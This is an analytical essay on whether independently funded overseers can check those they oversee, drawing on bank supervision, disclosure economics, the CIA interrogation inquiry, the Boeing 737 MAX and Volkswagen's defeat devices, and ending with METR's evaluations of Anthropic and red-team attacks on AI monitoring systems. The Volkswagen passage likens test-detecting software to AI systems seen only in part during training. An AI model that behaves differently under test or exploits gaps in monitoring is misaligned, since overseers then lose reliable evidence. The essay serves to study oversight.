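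Banks responded to the tougher examiners. While a federal body was in charge, they reported more bad loans, held somewhat more capital and made lower profits. Some began to adjust their books in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived. Any such preparation would make the measured difference in ratings smaller than the real one.

Agarwal and colleagues found several signs that state examiners were too soft, rather than federal examiners too harsh. Banks that federal examiners had rated much worse than state examiners had were more likely to get into serious trouble later, and the gap between the two sets of ratings was larger in states where more banks failed. Lending grew no more slowly under federal examiners, at least in the short run. These are correlations, and the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* says only that the inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

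The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers comments on an early version of their study. Two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve banks at the time, and state regulators complained of bias. The complaint was reasonable, since the Federal Reserve was one of the supervisors being compared, and the results favored it. But the rotation rule gave the researchers little freedom to choose a sample that would do so.

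The rotation makes this good evidence that the examiners differ, but it doesn't show why. Fees may be one reason. State fees rise with a bank's assets, and state examiners were about 30% more lenient, relative to federal ones, towards a bank one standard deviation larger. But the researchers didn't have figures for the fees themselves, and bank size could matter for other reasons. Large banks also employ more local people, are harder to understand and can more easily leave for another supervisor.

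Other explanations have better support. When local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal examiners grew by about half. State officials seem to have gone easier on banks when they feared for local jobs and lending, which is when weak banks are most dangerous. States that spent more on training their examiners were less lenient. The researchers found no sign that examiners were hoping for jobs in finance. States whose examiners more often moved into the industry were tougher, perhaps because they had more capable staff. Career histories were also a poor guide to leniency among the Australian nursing-home inspectors.

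### When overseers compete for clients

The rotation stops a bank from choosing its next examiner, but the bank can still apply to a different authority to change its charter. If that authority accepts it, the old supervisor loses the bank and any fees it paid. State banking departments have advertised how accessible they are to bankers. A reasonable argument for this competition is that it gives banks an escape from an arbitrary supervisor and can push supervisors to drop rules that serve no purpose.

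A bank can also escape a supervisor who is right. In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, became a thrift, a type of bank that specialises in home loans. That moved it from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve to the Office of Thrift Supervision. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official inquiry into the financial crisis, explain that the comptroller's office had been examining Countrywide's property appraisals more closely. The Federal Reserve had criticised a type of mortgage that let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed, so that their debt could grow. Baker, in *Post Uncovers Countrywide's Regulator Shopping*, wrote that Countrywide wanted less scrutiny of its lending. Within a year Countrywide was in deep trouble, and Bank of America bought it.

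Countrywide's losses came largely from loans it had made before switching to the thrift office, so the office didn't cause its collapse. The case shows how a company can respond to an unwelcome finding by switching regulators, without disputing the finding, hiding evidence or paying anyone off.

The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* argued that the thrift office and the comptroller's office relied on fees from the banks they chartered, had come to see those banks as customers, and avoided actions that might drive a bank to another charter. The center was campaigning for a new consumer agency. Its own account also weakens the argument a little, because the comptroller's office had put pressure on Countrywide despite depending on fees.

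A rough calculation shows why large clients have the most power here. A bank gains by moving if

D × T > M

where D is what it saves each year under the more lenient supervisor, T is the number of years it expects the savings to last, and M is the cost of moving. Suppose lighter supervision would save a small bank $200,000 a year for five years, and moving costs $3 million. The bank stays. A bank fifty times as large might save $10 million a year, or $50 million in all. Its cost of moving is higher, but probably not by much, because Agarwal and colleagues note that the costs of changing charter are largely fixed. If fees rise with assets, the supervisor also loses about fifty times as much income when the large bank goes. It therefore has most to fear from the banks whose failure would do most damage.

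Few banks in the rotation changed charter, and those that did were no more likely to have one kind of examiner than the other. This doesn't rule out that supervisors are lenient for fear of losing banks, because a bank has no need to leave if its supervisor gives way in time. Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks' decisions to enter or relocate to a state were related to how lenient its supervisors were.

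Competition between supervisors can do harm even when no bank switches from one to another. State and federal supervisors generally both oversaw a state bank every year until they began taking turns. State banks' ratings then became more lenient than those of similar national banks and thrifts. The tougher supervisor kept all its legal powers, but it now shared control with a more lenient one that could undo some of its work.

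In Gujarat, auditors competed even more directly to give factories the answers they wanted at a low price. Before the experiment, auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, far less than the sampling it was supposed to describe. This qualifies Acemoglu's finding that competition between audit firms makes collusion less likely, because the effect of competition depends on what buyers want. A factory that only needs a document for the regulator has no reason to pay for an accurate one, so a truthful auditor can't attract clients.

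After the financial crisis, Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, and its banks passed to other federal supervisors in 2011. That left banks with one fewer supervisor to switch to, but they can still choose between state and national charters.

Anyone designing a new system of oversight should probably consider who picks the overseer and who can drop it before considering where the money comes from. Payment has some effect of its own, because a fee makes a client worth keeping. So does payment in kind, such as the free computing credits that AI companies give some outside evaluators. But no study here changed only the source of the money. The bond ratings study comes closest, and it found an effect of a fifth of a rating category. The much larger improvement in Gujarat came when factories also lost the power to choose their auditors and someone rechecked the readings.

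## Does independent funding help when the overseen supply the evidence?

In Gujarat, the engineers who back-checked the auditors could take their own samples from the same chimneys. Many overseers can't collect their own evidence this way. The CIA doesn't pay for the Senate committee that oversees it, and Boeing can't cut the budget of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the CIA and Boeing held most of the evidence that these overseers needed. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when such an overseer can still learn the truth, and a lot depends on whether it knows what evidence exists.

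### When silence gives a firm away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that an informed party can reveal everything even when no law requires it to. Economists call this result unravelling. Both papers are mainly about sellers and buyers, but Milgrom also had regulated firms and their regulators in mind.

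Suppose an inspector has to judge a plant whose safety grade is equally likely to be 1 (worst), 2, 3, 4 or 5 (best). The manager knows the grade and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing, but can't lie. The inspector treats the plant according to the grade she expects it to have, so the manager wants her to expect a high one.

If she assumes that a silent plant is average, plants with grades 4 and 5 do better by proving their grades. That changes what silence means, and the reasoning continues:

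| Plants that might still be silent | Their average grade | Plants that now gain by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Grades 1 to 5 | 3 | Grades 4 and 5 |
| Grades 1 to 3 | 2 | Grade 3 |
| Grades 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Grade 2 |
| Grade 1 | 1 | None |

The inspector learns every plant's grade, because only the worst plants have no reason to disclose theirs. Grossman made the same point with boxes of apples. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" on a box should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. He showed that this reasoning holds even with a single seller. This matters for oversight because an overseer usually can't get a company's records from a competitor.

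If these assumptions hold, relying on the plant for information does no harm. The inspector can do without a subpoena or her own instruments as long as she is sceptical enough to give grade 1 to a plant that discloses nothing. Independent funding would then help a great deal, because an inspector who needs the plant's money next year may not dare to be that sceptical.

The assumptions are strong, though. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer must be able to detect when the seller is withholding something. In effect, she must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

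The buyer must also have time to take in the evidence. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only some of the seller's data, so the seller shows her the most favourable items. If a plant has twenty test results and the inspector can study three, the manager will show her the best three. She can infer that the other seventeen are no better than the worst of those three, but she can't tell how much worse they are.

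Disclosure can also harm those who disclose, as when a firm gives away a trade secret or an intelligence agency exposes a source. According to teaching notes from Duke University (2025), silence then no longer implies the worst, because the news may not have been good enough to justify the harm.

Even when the conditions are right, people may not be sceptical enough of silence. In a laboratory game reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players with private information revealed it when it was good and withheld it when it was bad. Many of the players on the other side assumed the withheld information was better than it was, unless they received repeated feedback. An inspector who sees many plants and later learns how they turned out may get that feedback, but a committee that carries out one large inquiry in a decade won't.

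### When there may be nothing to hide

Scepticism is much less effective when the overseer can't tell whether the evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that they could reveal without hurting the business. His later work explains that investors can't distinguish a manager who has bad news from one who has no news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent without revealing it.

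The plants can illustrate this too. Suppose only a share h of them have tested themselves, and an untested plant can't prove that it has no results. Untested plants have an average grade of 3. If n of the five grades stay silent after testing, and those grades add up to T, the inspector should expect a silent plant to have the grade

s = [3(1 − h) + hT/5] ÷ [(1 − h) + hn/5]

A tested plant withholds its result if its true grade is below s. When half the plants have results, tested plants with grades 1 and 2 withhold theirs, so n is 2, T is 3, and s is about 2.6. Plants with grade 3 still report their results, and no plant has a reason to change its choice.

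| Share of plants with results | Tested plants that stay silent | Expected grade of a silent plant | Share of silent plants hiding results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Grade 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 90% | Grade 1 | 1.7 | 64% |
| 50% | Grades 1 and 2 | 2.6 | 29% |
| 10% | Grades 1 and 2 | 2.9 | 4% |

The inspector is fully rational in every row. She knows that some silent plants are hiding bad results, so she marks down every silent plant, including those with no results to report. She can't do better without learning which plants ran tests. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, likewise found that this kind of doubt leads to partial disclosure.

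Penalties for hiding results can backfire. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye 2015) describes a seller who must compensate the buyer in proportion to the overpayment if investigators catch the seller hiding bad news. In a wide range of cases, larger penalties lead the seller to disclose less often. This seems to be because buyers who expect compensation will pay more when the seller discloses nothing, which makes silence more attractive.

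A fine paid to the state wouldn't reassure buyers in this way. But it would do little in Dye's model if it were also proportional to the overpayment, because a seller who is nearly indifferent between disclosing and staying silent gains almost nothing by staying silent, and so would owe almost nothing. A fixed fine should work better.

Any penalty for hiding results also gives a firm a reason not to find out. A firm that never runs the test has no results to hide and so breaks no rule. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring the firm to run the test and to register it before anyone knows the result. American law has required companies to register most later-stage drug trials since 2007. Registration shows regulators and other researchers that a trial took place, so they can notice if the results never appear.

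### Choosing what to investigate

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that the evidence already existed. A firm that designs its own tests has another advantage, even if it hides nothing.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) explains this with a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both mistakes, so she convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but the law makes him report the full outcome truthfully.

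Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because guilt is less likely than innocence. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead her to convict 30%. The prosecutor can do better with a blunter one. Out of 100 defendants, his best investigation works as follows:

- It points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants.
- It also points to guilt for 30 of the 70 innocent ones (three in seven).
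- It clears the other 40.

When the result points to guilt, the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

This investigation does not help the judge decide more cases correctly. With it, she is right in 70 cases, convicting 30 guilty defendants and clearing 40 innocent ones. She would also have been right in 70 cases if she had ignored it and acquitted everyone.

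The same arithmetic applies to a regulator that approves designs. Suppose 30% of a company's designs are safe, and the regulator approves any design it thinks is at least 50% likely to be safe. The company chooses tests that every safe design and three in seven unsafe designs will pass. It reports every result truthfully, and the regulator approves 60% of the designs, half of which are unsafe. This happens whatever the regulator's budget is, and without anyone lying.

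A stricter standard of proof helps. If the prior probability is μ and the overseer acts only when it is at least t sure, the largest share of cases that can go the other side's way is

μ / t

At a threshold of 50%, the conviction rate is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. At 90%, it falls to about 33%, and only about 3 innocent defendants in every 100 cases go to prison. But the judge has to commit to the higher standard in advance, because she would prefer to convict a defendant who is 60% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor who expects her to give in will design his investigation to meet only the lower standard. A statute that fixes the standard can remove her temptation to give in.

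Kamenica and Gentzkow also found that the judge sometimes convicts an innocent defendant but never acquits a guilty one. An overseer who relies on tests designed by the company should therefore trust a bad result much more than a good one.

The example understates the overseer's difficulty in one way, because the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, while a regulator may not know which tests the company considered and rejected. It also overstates the difficulty by letting the prosecutor set exactly how often the investigation goes wrong. Few companies can do that, but many can choose between a test that is likely to reveal a fault and one that isn't.

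### The Senate committee and the CIA

In December 2007, the Senate's intelligence committee learned from a newspaper that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of early interrogations of detainees. The CIA's director told the committee that written cables about the interrogations were a more than adequate substitute, according to a speech by Senator Dianne Feinstein, who later chaired the committee (Feinstein (2014), in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*). Two committee staff members spent many months reading the cables and found that the CIA had treated detainees far more harshly than it had told the committee. In March 2009, the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole programme.

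The committee wanted the CIA to send the documents to the committee's offices, as in earlier inquiries. The CIA proposed that committee staff read them at a building in northern Virginia, on a computer network that the agency would run. The committee agreed, on the condition that no one at the CIA except technical staff could access its part of the network. Committee staff had to wait while contractors read each page. More than 6.2 million pages arrived without an index, and staff had to ask the CIA for a search tool.

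In May 2010 staff noticed that documents they had already been given were missing. Feinstein said CIA personnel first denied removing them, then blamed contractors, and then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. She counted about 920 missing documents or pages. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015) put the number at 926 and said they had been transferred to the staff by mistake, before lawyers had checked whether the President might claim a privilege over them. According to the report, the CIA returned most of them after the White House had checked.

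Whichever account is closer to the truth, the CIA could take evidence back without asking because it ran the network. The committee could object only because its staff had already seen the documents and so knew that the evidence existed, as Milgrom's result requires. If the CIA had withheld the documents from the start, staff probably couldn't have known that anything was missing.

Staff also found drafts of a review that CIA officers had written for Leon Panetta, then the director, summarising the material the agency was giving the committee. According to Feinstein, the officers acknowledged serious wrongdoing in this review and agreed with the committee on points that the CIA disputed in its official response in June 2013. Most of the drafts later disappeared from the committee's part of the network. By then staff had printed copies, and they moved part of the review to a safe in the Senate's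 own offices.

The CIA regarded the review as internal and thought the committee shouldn't have it. In January 2014 its officers searched the committee's files to find out whether staff had copies. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) found that five employees, two lawyers and three technical staff, had improperly gained or arranged access to the committee's drives. The technical staff had also shown "a lack of candor" in interviews with investigators.

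The CIA Office of Inspector General's fuller *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) describes three searches of the drive by technical staff between 9 and 12 January. The lawyers told a separate monitoring team that the director, John Brennan, had ordered its part of the work, but investigators found no evidence that he had. Brennan told everyone to stop on 14 January, but the agency's security office went ahead with its own review and reconstructed some of the emails committee staff had sent one another.

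In February the CIA's acting general counsel referred the committee's staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. Feinstein described the referral as a possible attempt to intimidate her staff. The inspector general later found that it had no factual basis and relied on inaccurate information from the two lawyers. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side, and Brennan apologised to Feinstein and the committee's senior Republican, PBS reported.

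The CIA board partly defended the officers. It found that the two sides had never signed a final agreement about access, and that the agency had often searched the committee's side for particular documents, sometimes because staff asked it to. Everyone who logged in also accepted a warning that the government might monitor their use. These points make the officers' behaviour easier to understand, but they also show how weak the committee's position was. It had accepted the building and the network to get started, and left who could look at its files to be settled as problems came up.

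The committee still released a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, after months of argument with the CIA and the White House over what to black out (some AI companies have similar power over outside evaluators' reports). The full study stayed classified. The committee concluded that the CIA's interrogations were more brutal than the agency had admitted and were not an effective way to get intelligence. The CIA accepted some of the criticism but disputed other parts, including the conclusion about effectiveness.

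Independent funding clearly helped. The committee could spend more than five years on the inquiry, and the CIA couldn't cut the committee's budget or fire its staff. But funding doesn't explain how the committee learned what had happened. The committee relied mainly on cables that CIA officers had written years earlier to tell their headquarters what was happening at the detention sites. The agency owned the cables, but the officers had not written them to persuade a Senate committee. The copy in the Senate safe then gave the committee something to compare with the agency's official response.

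The inspector general was another source of evidence. He worked inside the CIA, about as close to the overseen party as an overseer can be, but only the President could remove him. The committee couldn't get answers from Brennan about who had authorised the search of the drives, but the inspector general's office could interview the people who had carried it out.

Nobody can now compare the destroyed videotapes with the cables, so if the cables understated what happened, the committee's study did too. The committee also didn't interview the officers involved, partly because of a criminal investigation. Critics reasonably complained that the study therefore missed context that wasn't in the documents.

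### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA must certify a new aircraft before American airlines can fly it. The agency's money comes from Congress, largely through taxes on air travel. But for decades the FAA has let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this authority, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. Boeing selected these employees and paid their salaries, so many of the people acting for the FAA depended on Boeing for their jobs, even though the agency's own funding was secure.

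There is a decent argument for delegation. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft far better than the FAA's do, and Congress would have to pay for thousands of specialists to replace them. The system also had a good safety record for many years.

The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In 2016 Boeing expanded the software so that it worked at low speeds and could move the tail about four times as far as originally designed. The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed didn't know about this change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group.

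A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS repeatedly.

The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. In a 2012 simulator session, for example, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the session, but the FAA didn't hear of it.

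The FAA couldn't have treated Boeing's silence as bad news the way Grossman and Milgrom describe, because it had no reason to think there was a test result to ask for. Dye's account fits much better. The four-second assumption is closer to the prosecutor's choice of investigation, since a company can honestly report the results of an analysis that assumes a quick-reacting pilot and still make a dangerous system look acceptable.

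Besides missing information, the House committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the FAA's own specialists. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of responding employees with delegated authority said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA's independent funding did not protect these employees from that pressure.

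The crashes produced evidence that Boeing couldn't control. Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators had the flight recorders, and satellite data showed the two aircraft had followed similar paths. But the FAA was slow to act on the evidence it already had. In December 2018, after the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had warned pilots and told them how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China and many other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did.

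Congress changed the rules on delegation in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. The law also penalises managers who interfere with those employees, and it limits delegation of critical new design features until the FAA has reviewed them. The duty to disclose should help when the FAA later learns of something a manufacturer withheld, but it helps less if the information never comes out.

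Evidence can also be missing because nobody recorded it. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had removed it for a repair and put it back without four bolts. Investigators asked for the record of the removal, but nobody had created one. A right to see every document in the factory wouldn't have revealed the mistake, but an inspector who checked for the bolts before workers covered the area could have found it. The FAA responded by limiting how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build and sending more of its own inspectors to the factory.

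The FAA has since returned some authority to Boeing. It had taken over issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX in 2019, and for each new 787 in 2022. In June 2025 it renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years, and that September it let Boeing issue some of the final certificates again, in alternate weeks with the FAA. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch production more closely.

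The alternating weeks resemble the schedule under which state and federal examiners took turns at American banks, and could be just as informative. If the FAA found many more defects in its weeks than Boeing found in the others, it would have good evidence that Boeing's inspectors were missing or ignoring problems. But Boeing knows whose week it is and could deliver its most troublesome aircraft in its own weeks. Random assignment would make the comparison fairer.

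### Volkswagen

American regulators had their own laboratories, so they didn't have to take Volkswagen's word about the pollution from its diesel cars. But the test followed a published routine, with the car on rollers and its steering wheel still. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised these conditions, turned the pollution controls up for the test, and turned them down on the road. The regulators saw only part of the car's behaviour, and Volkswagen could predict which part. People who train AI systems also see only part of a system's behaviour.

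In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid for the study, which cost less than $100,000. The council had expected to show that diesel cars in the United States were cleaner than those in Europe. Instead, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, though both had passed the laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation.

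The engineers didn't know why the Volkswagens polluted so much. California's regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency pressed Volkswagen for more than a year, and it offered technical explanations and a recall that fixed little. In September 2015, after the regulators had refused to approve its next year's models, the company admitted using software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The road measurements revealed the excess emissions, but the regulators needed the power to withhold approval to get an honest explanation.

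In the road tests, Volkswagen did not control the road, the instruments or the people who read them. Regulators also owned the equipment and employed the staff in the laboratory, but Volkswagen defeated the tests there because it knew their conditions in advance.

### What an overseer can buy with its own money

An independently funded overseer that relies only on evidence from the party it oversees still faces the problems described by Dye and by Kamenica and Gentzkow. If it spends the money on its own measurements, it can change how that party behaves.

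Return to the company with 100 designs, whose tests lead the regulator to approve 30 safe ones and 30 unsafe ones. Let G be the company's gain from each approval. Suppose the regulator now rechecks one approved design in five, chosen at random, with an accurate test that the company can't predict. If an unsafe design fails, the company loses the approval and pays a penalty F. Passing an unsafe design is then worthwhile for the company only if

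0.8G > 0.2F, or F < 4G

Even if the regulator rechecks only a fifth of the approvals, a penalty of more than four times the gain makes it better for the company to choose tests that unsafe designs fail. The regulator still gets most of its information from the company.

This calculation depends on an accurate test that the company can't recognise. Volkswagen's emissions scandal cost it more than €30 billion, so the penalty was large, but the company probably thought nobody would catch it. It was nearly right as long as regulators tested only in the laboratory.

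Some evidence is much harder to recheck than exhaust fumes. The FAA can measure a bolt, but to discover how slowly a pilot might react to MCAS, it would have had to run its own simulator session, and first to know that the question was worth asking. The Senate committee couldn't rerun an interrogation. An overseer has to rely on records for past events, and the safest are those the overseen party made for its own use, before it had a reason to impress anyone. The overseer also needs to get copies early and keep them where the overseen party can't reach them.

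## Can evaluators who work by an AI company's permission check that company?

Outside evaluators of AI companies are in much the same position as the Senate staff who read CIA cables on the CIA's own network. The best evidence about an advanced AI model is on its developer's computers, and the developer largely decides which outsiders may see that evidence.

### How evaluators got inside

Evaluators have usually tested a model briefly before its release. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems, tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5.1 and published a summary in September (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR access to the model for 10 business days, but METR relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, which included scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an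 interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. In November, METR (2026) disclosed the same editing arrangement for the next model, Mythos 5.2.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. He argued that outsiders could verify promises to slow down only if companies took in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. He committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" whatever other companies did, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Within days, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter welcomed similar calls from companies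 and linked to posts by Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. Anthropic also works with the biological-risk specialist SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

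OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has taken similar steps. In October one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, finished three weeks of attacks on the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour by its AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In November OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments. One of the assessors is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

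### What METR saw and what it could publish

In its biggest assessment of Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. This matters because a model that helps build its successor could shorten the time available for safety work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment, though AI companies give it free model credits.

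In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, and time with researchers who could explain the figures. This was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the models. The data covered 12 August to 29 October, so most of the work came before Anthropic announced that METR's staff had employee-like access.

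Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were quite uncertain, and said that 1.3 times or three times the old rate would not have surprised them. Their main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

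The private records also let METR check what Anthropic had told the public. In a risk report published in August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". An outsider with only the public report couldn't have made that criticism, because the published sentence was also consistent with a factor of 1.2.

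Anthropic could redact anything not already public from the report published by its evaluator, METR. In return, METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

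METR published Anthropic's explanation that the company wanted to keep confidential details from competitors who could use them to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the omissions made METR's work harder to check but said that the details were commercially sensitive. The reason is plausible because METR was studying what makes AI research faster, and a full account might have helped competitors speed up just as Amodei was asking everyone to slow down. But the same reason would also apply to embarrassing evidence on the subject, and readers can't tell how much of the missing material is embarrassing. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

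METR's right to describe the gaps is valuable because it lets readers know that the withheld evidence exists. In Dye's model of disclosure, silence protects a firm because nobody knows whether it has any information to withhold. METR's readers do know, but they still can't assume the worst about the evidence, as Grossman's buyers would, because a company with nothing embarrassing to hide would also want to keep its research methods secret.

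### How much to believe a verdict without its evidence

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a company's models pose a low risk. A candid evaluator with full access would reach the right verdict nine times in ten. A captured one would say that the risk was low whatever it saw. If the reader puts the chance that the evaluator is candid at t, then after a verdict of "low risk" the chance that the risk really is low becomes

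0.7(1 − 0.1t) ÷ [0.7(1 − 0.1t) + 0.3(1 − 0.9t)]

A captured evaluator never gives a verdict of "high risk", so a reader who sees one knows that it came from a candid evaluator.

| Chance that the evaluator is candid | Chance that risk is low after "low risk" | Chance that risk is high after "high risk" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 79% |
| 80% | 88% | 79% |
| 50% | 80% | 79% |
| 10% | 72% | 79% |

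Doubts about METR's independence therefore weaken its reassurances much more than its criticisms. If the evidence behind a reassuring verdict were published, other experts could check the reasoning, and readers wouldn't have to trust the evaluator as much. Redacting that evidence prevents the check, which reassuring verdicts need more than critical ones do.

The example assumes that bias can only make an evaluator more lenient. An evaluator whose donors worry about AI, or one with ties to a competitor, might tend to overstate risks, and readers would then have reason to discount its criticisms too.

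### Has METR softened its findings?

METR has reviewed several reports by Anthropic on the risks of its own models. The first, in October 2025, concerned whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low. A draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. METR explained that Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime.

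A good review should work this way, and the public got a better risk report. But anyone who sees only the final version can't tell whether Anthropic addressed a dropped objection or talked METR out of it. Anthropic had also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in the company's report. METR found the redactions small and reasonable, and persuaded the company to add some information about how its models differed.

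By March 2026 the exchange of information was fairly extensive. When METR reviewed the next such report, it read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions (METR, 2026). The same month, a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

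METR's review of May 2026 was much harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR replied that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. It found that:

- a survey of how staff used the model had too few respondents, poorly framed questions and answer options that were too coarse;
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no";
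- the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do such research in key fields.

METR also published its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what had changed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material behind the criticism, including the survey's questions and details of how Anthropic followed up with respondents. Supporters of close oversight could reasonably cite this case, since METR could criticise the survey in such detail partly because Anthropic had shared the questions.

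In November, alongside the larger assessment, METR reviewed the August risk report that had put the speed-up at less than two. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). This disagreement was substantial because a company's decisions about safeguards can depend on such thresholds.

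All this is good evidence that Anthropic has not captured METR. It is weaker evidence of what METR would do under real pressure, because METR agreed with Anthropic in October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026 that the risk was low. METR may have been right, but an evaluator that never contradicted a company's main conclusion would have given the same three verdicts. A harder test would come if METR thought a model was too dangerous to release and Anthropic was about to release it.

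### METR's dependence, input by input

Pfeffer and Salancik's three conditions give very different scores for the different things that METR needs.

| Input | Importance | Can Anthropic withhold it? | Alternatives | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | High | No | Many donors | Low |
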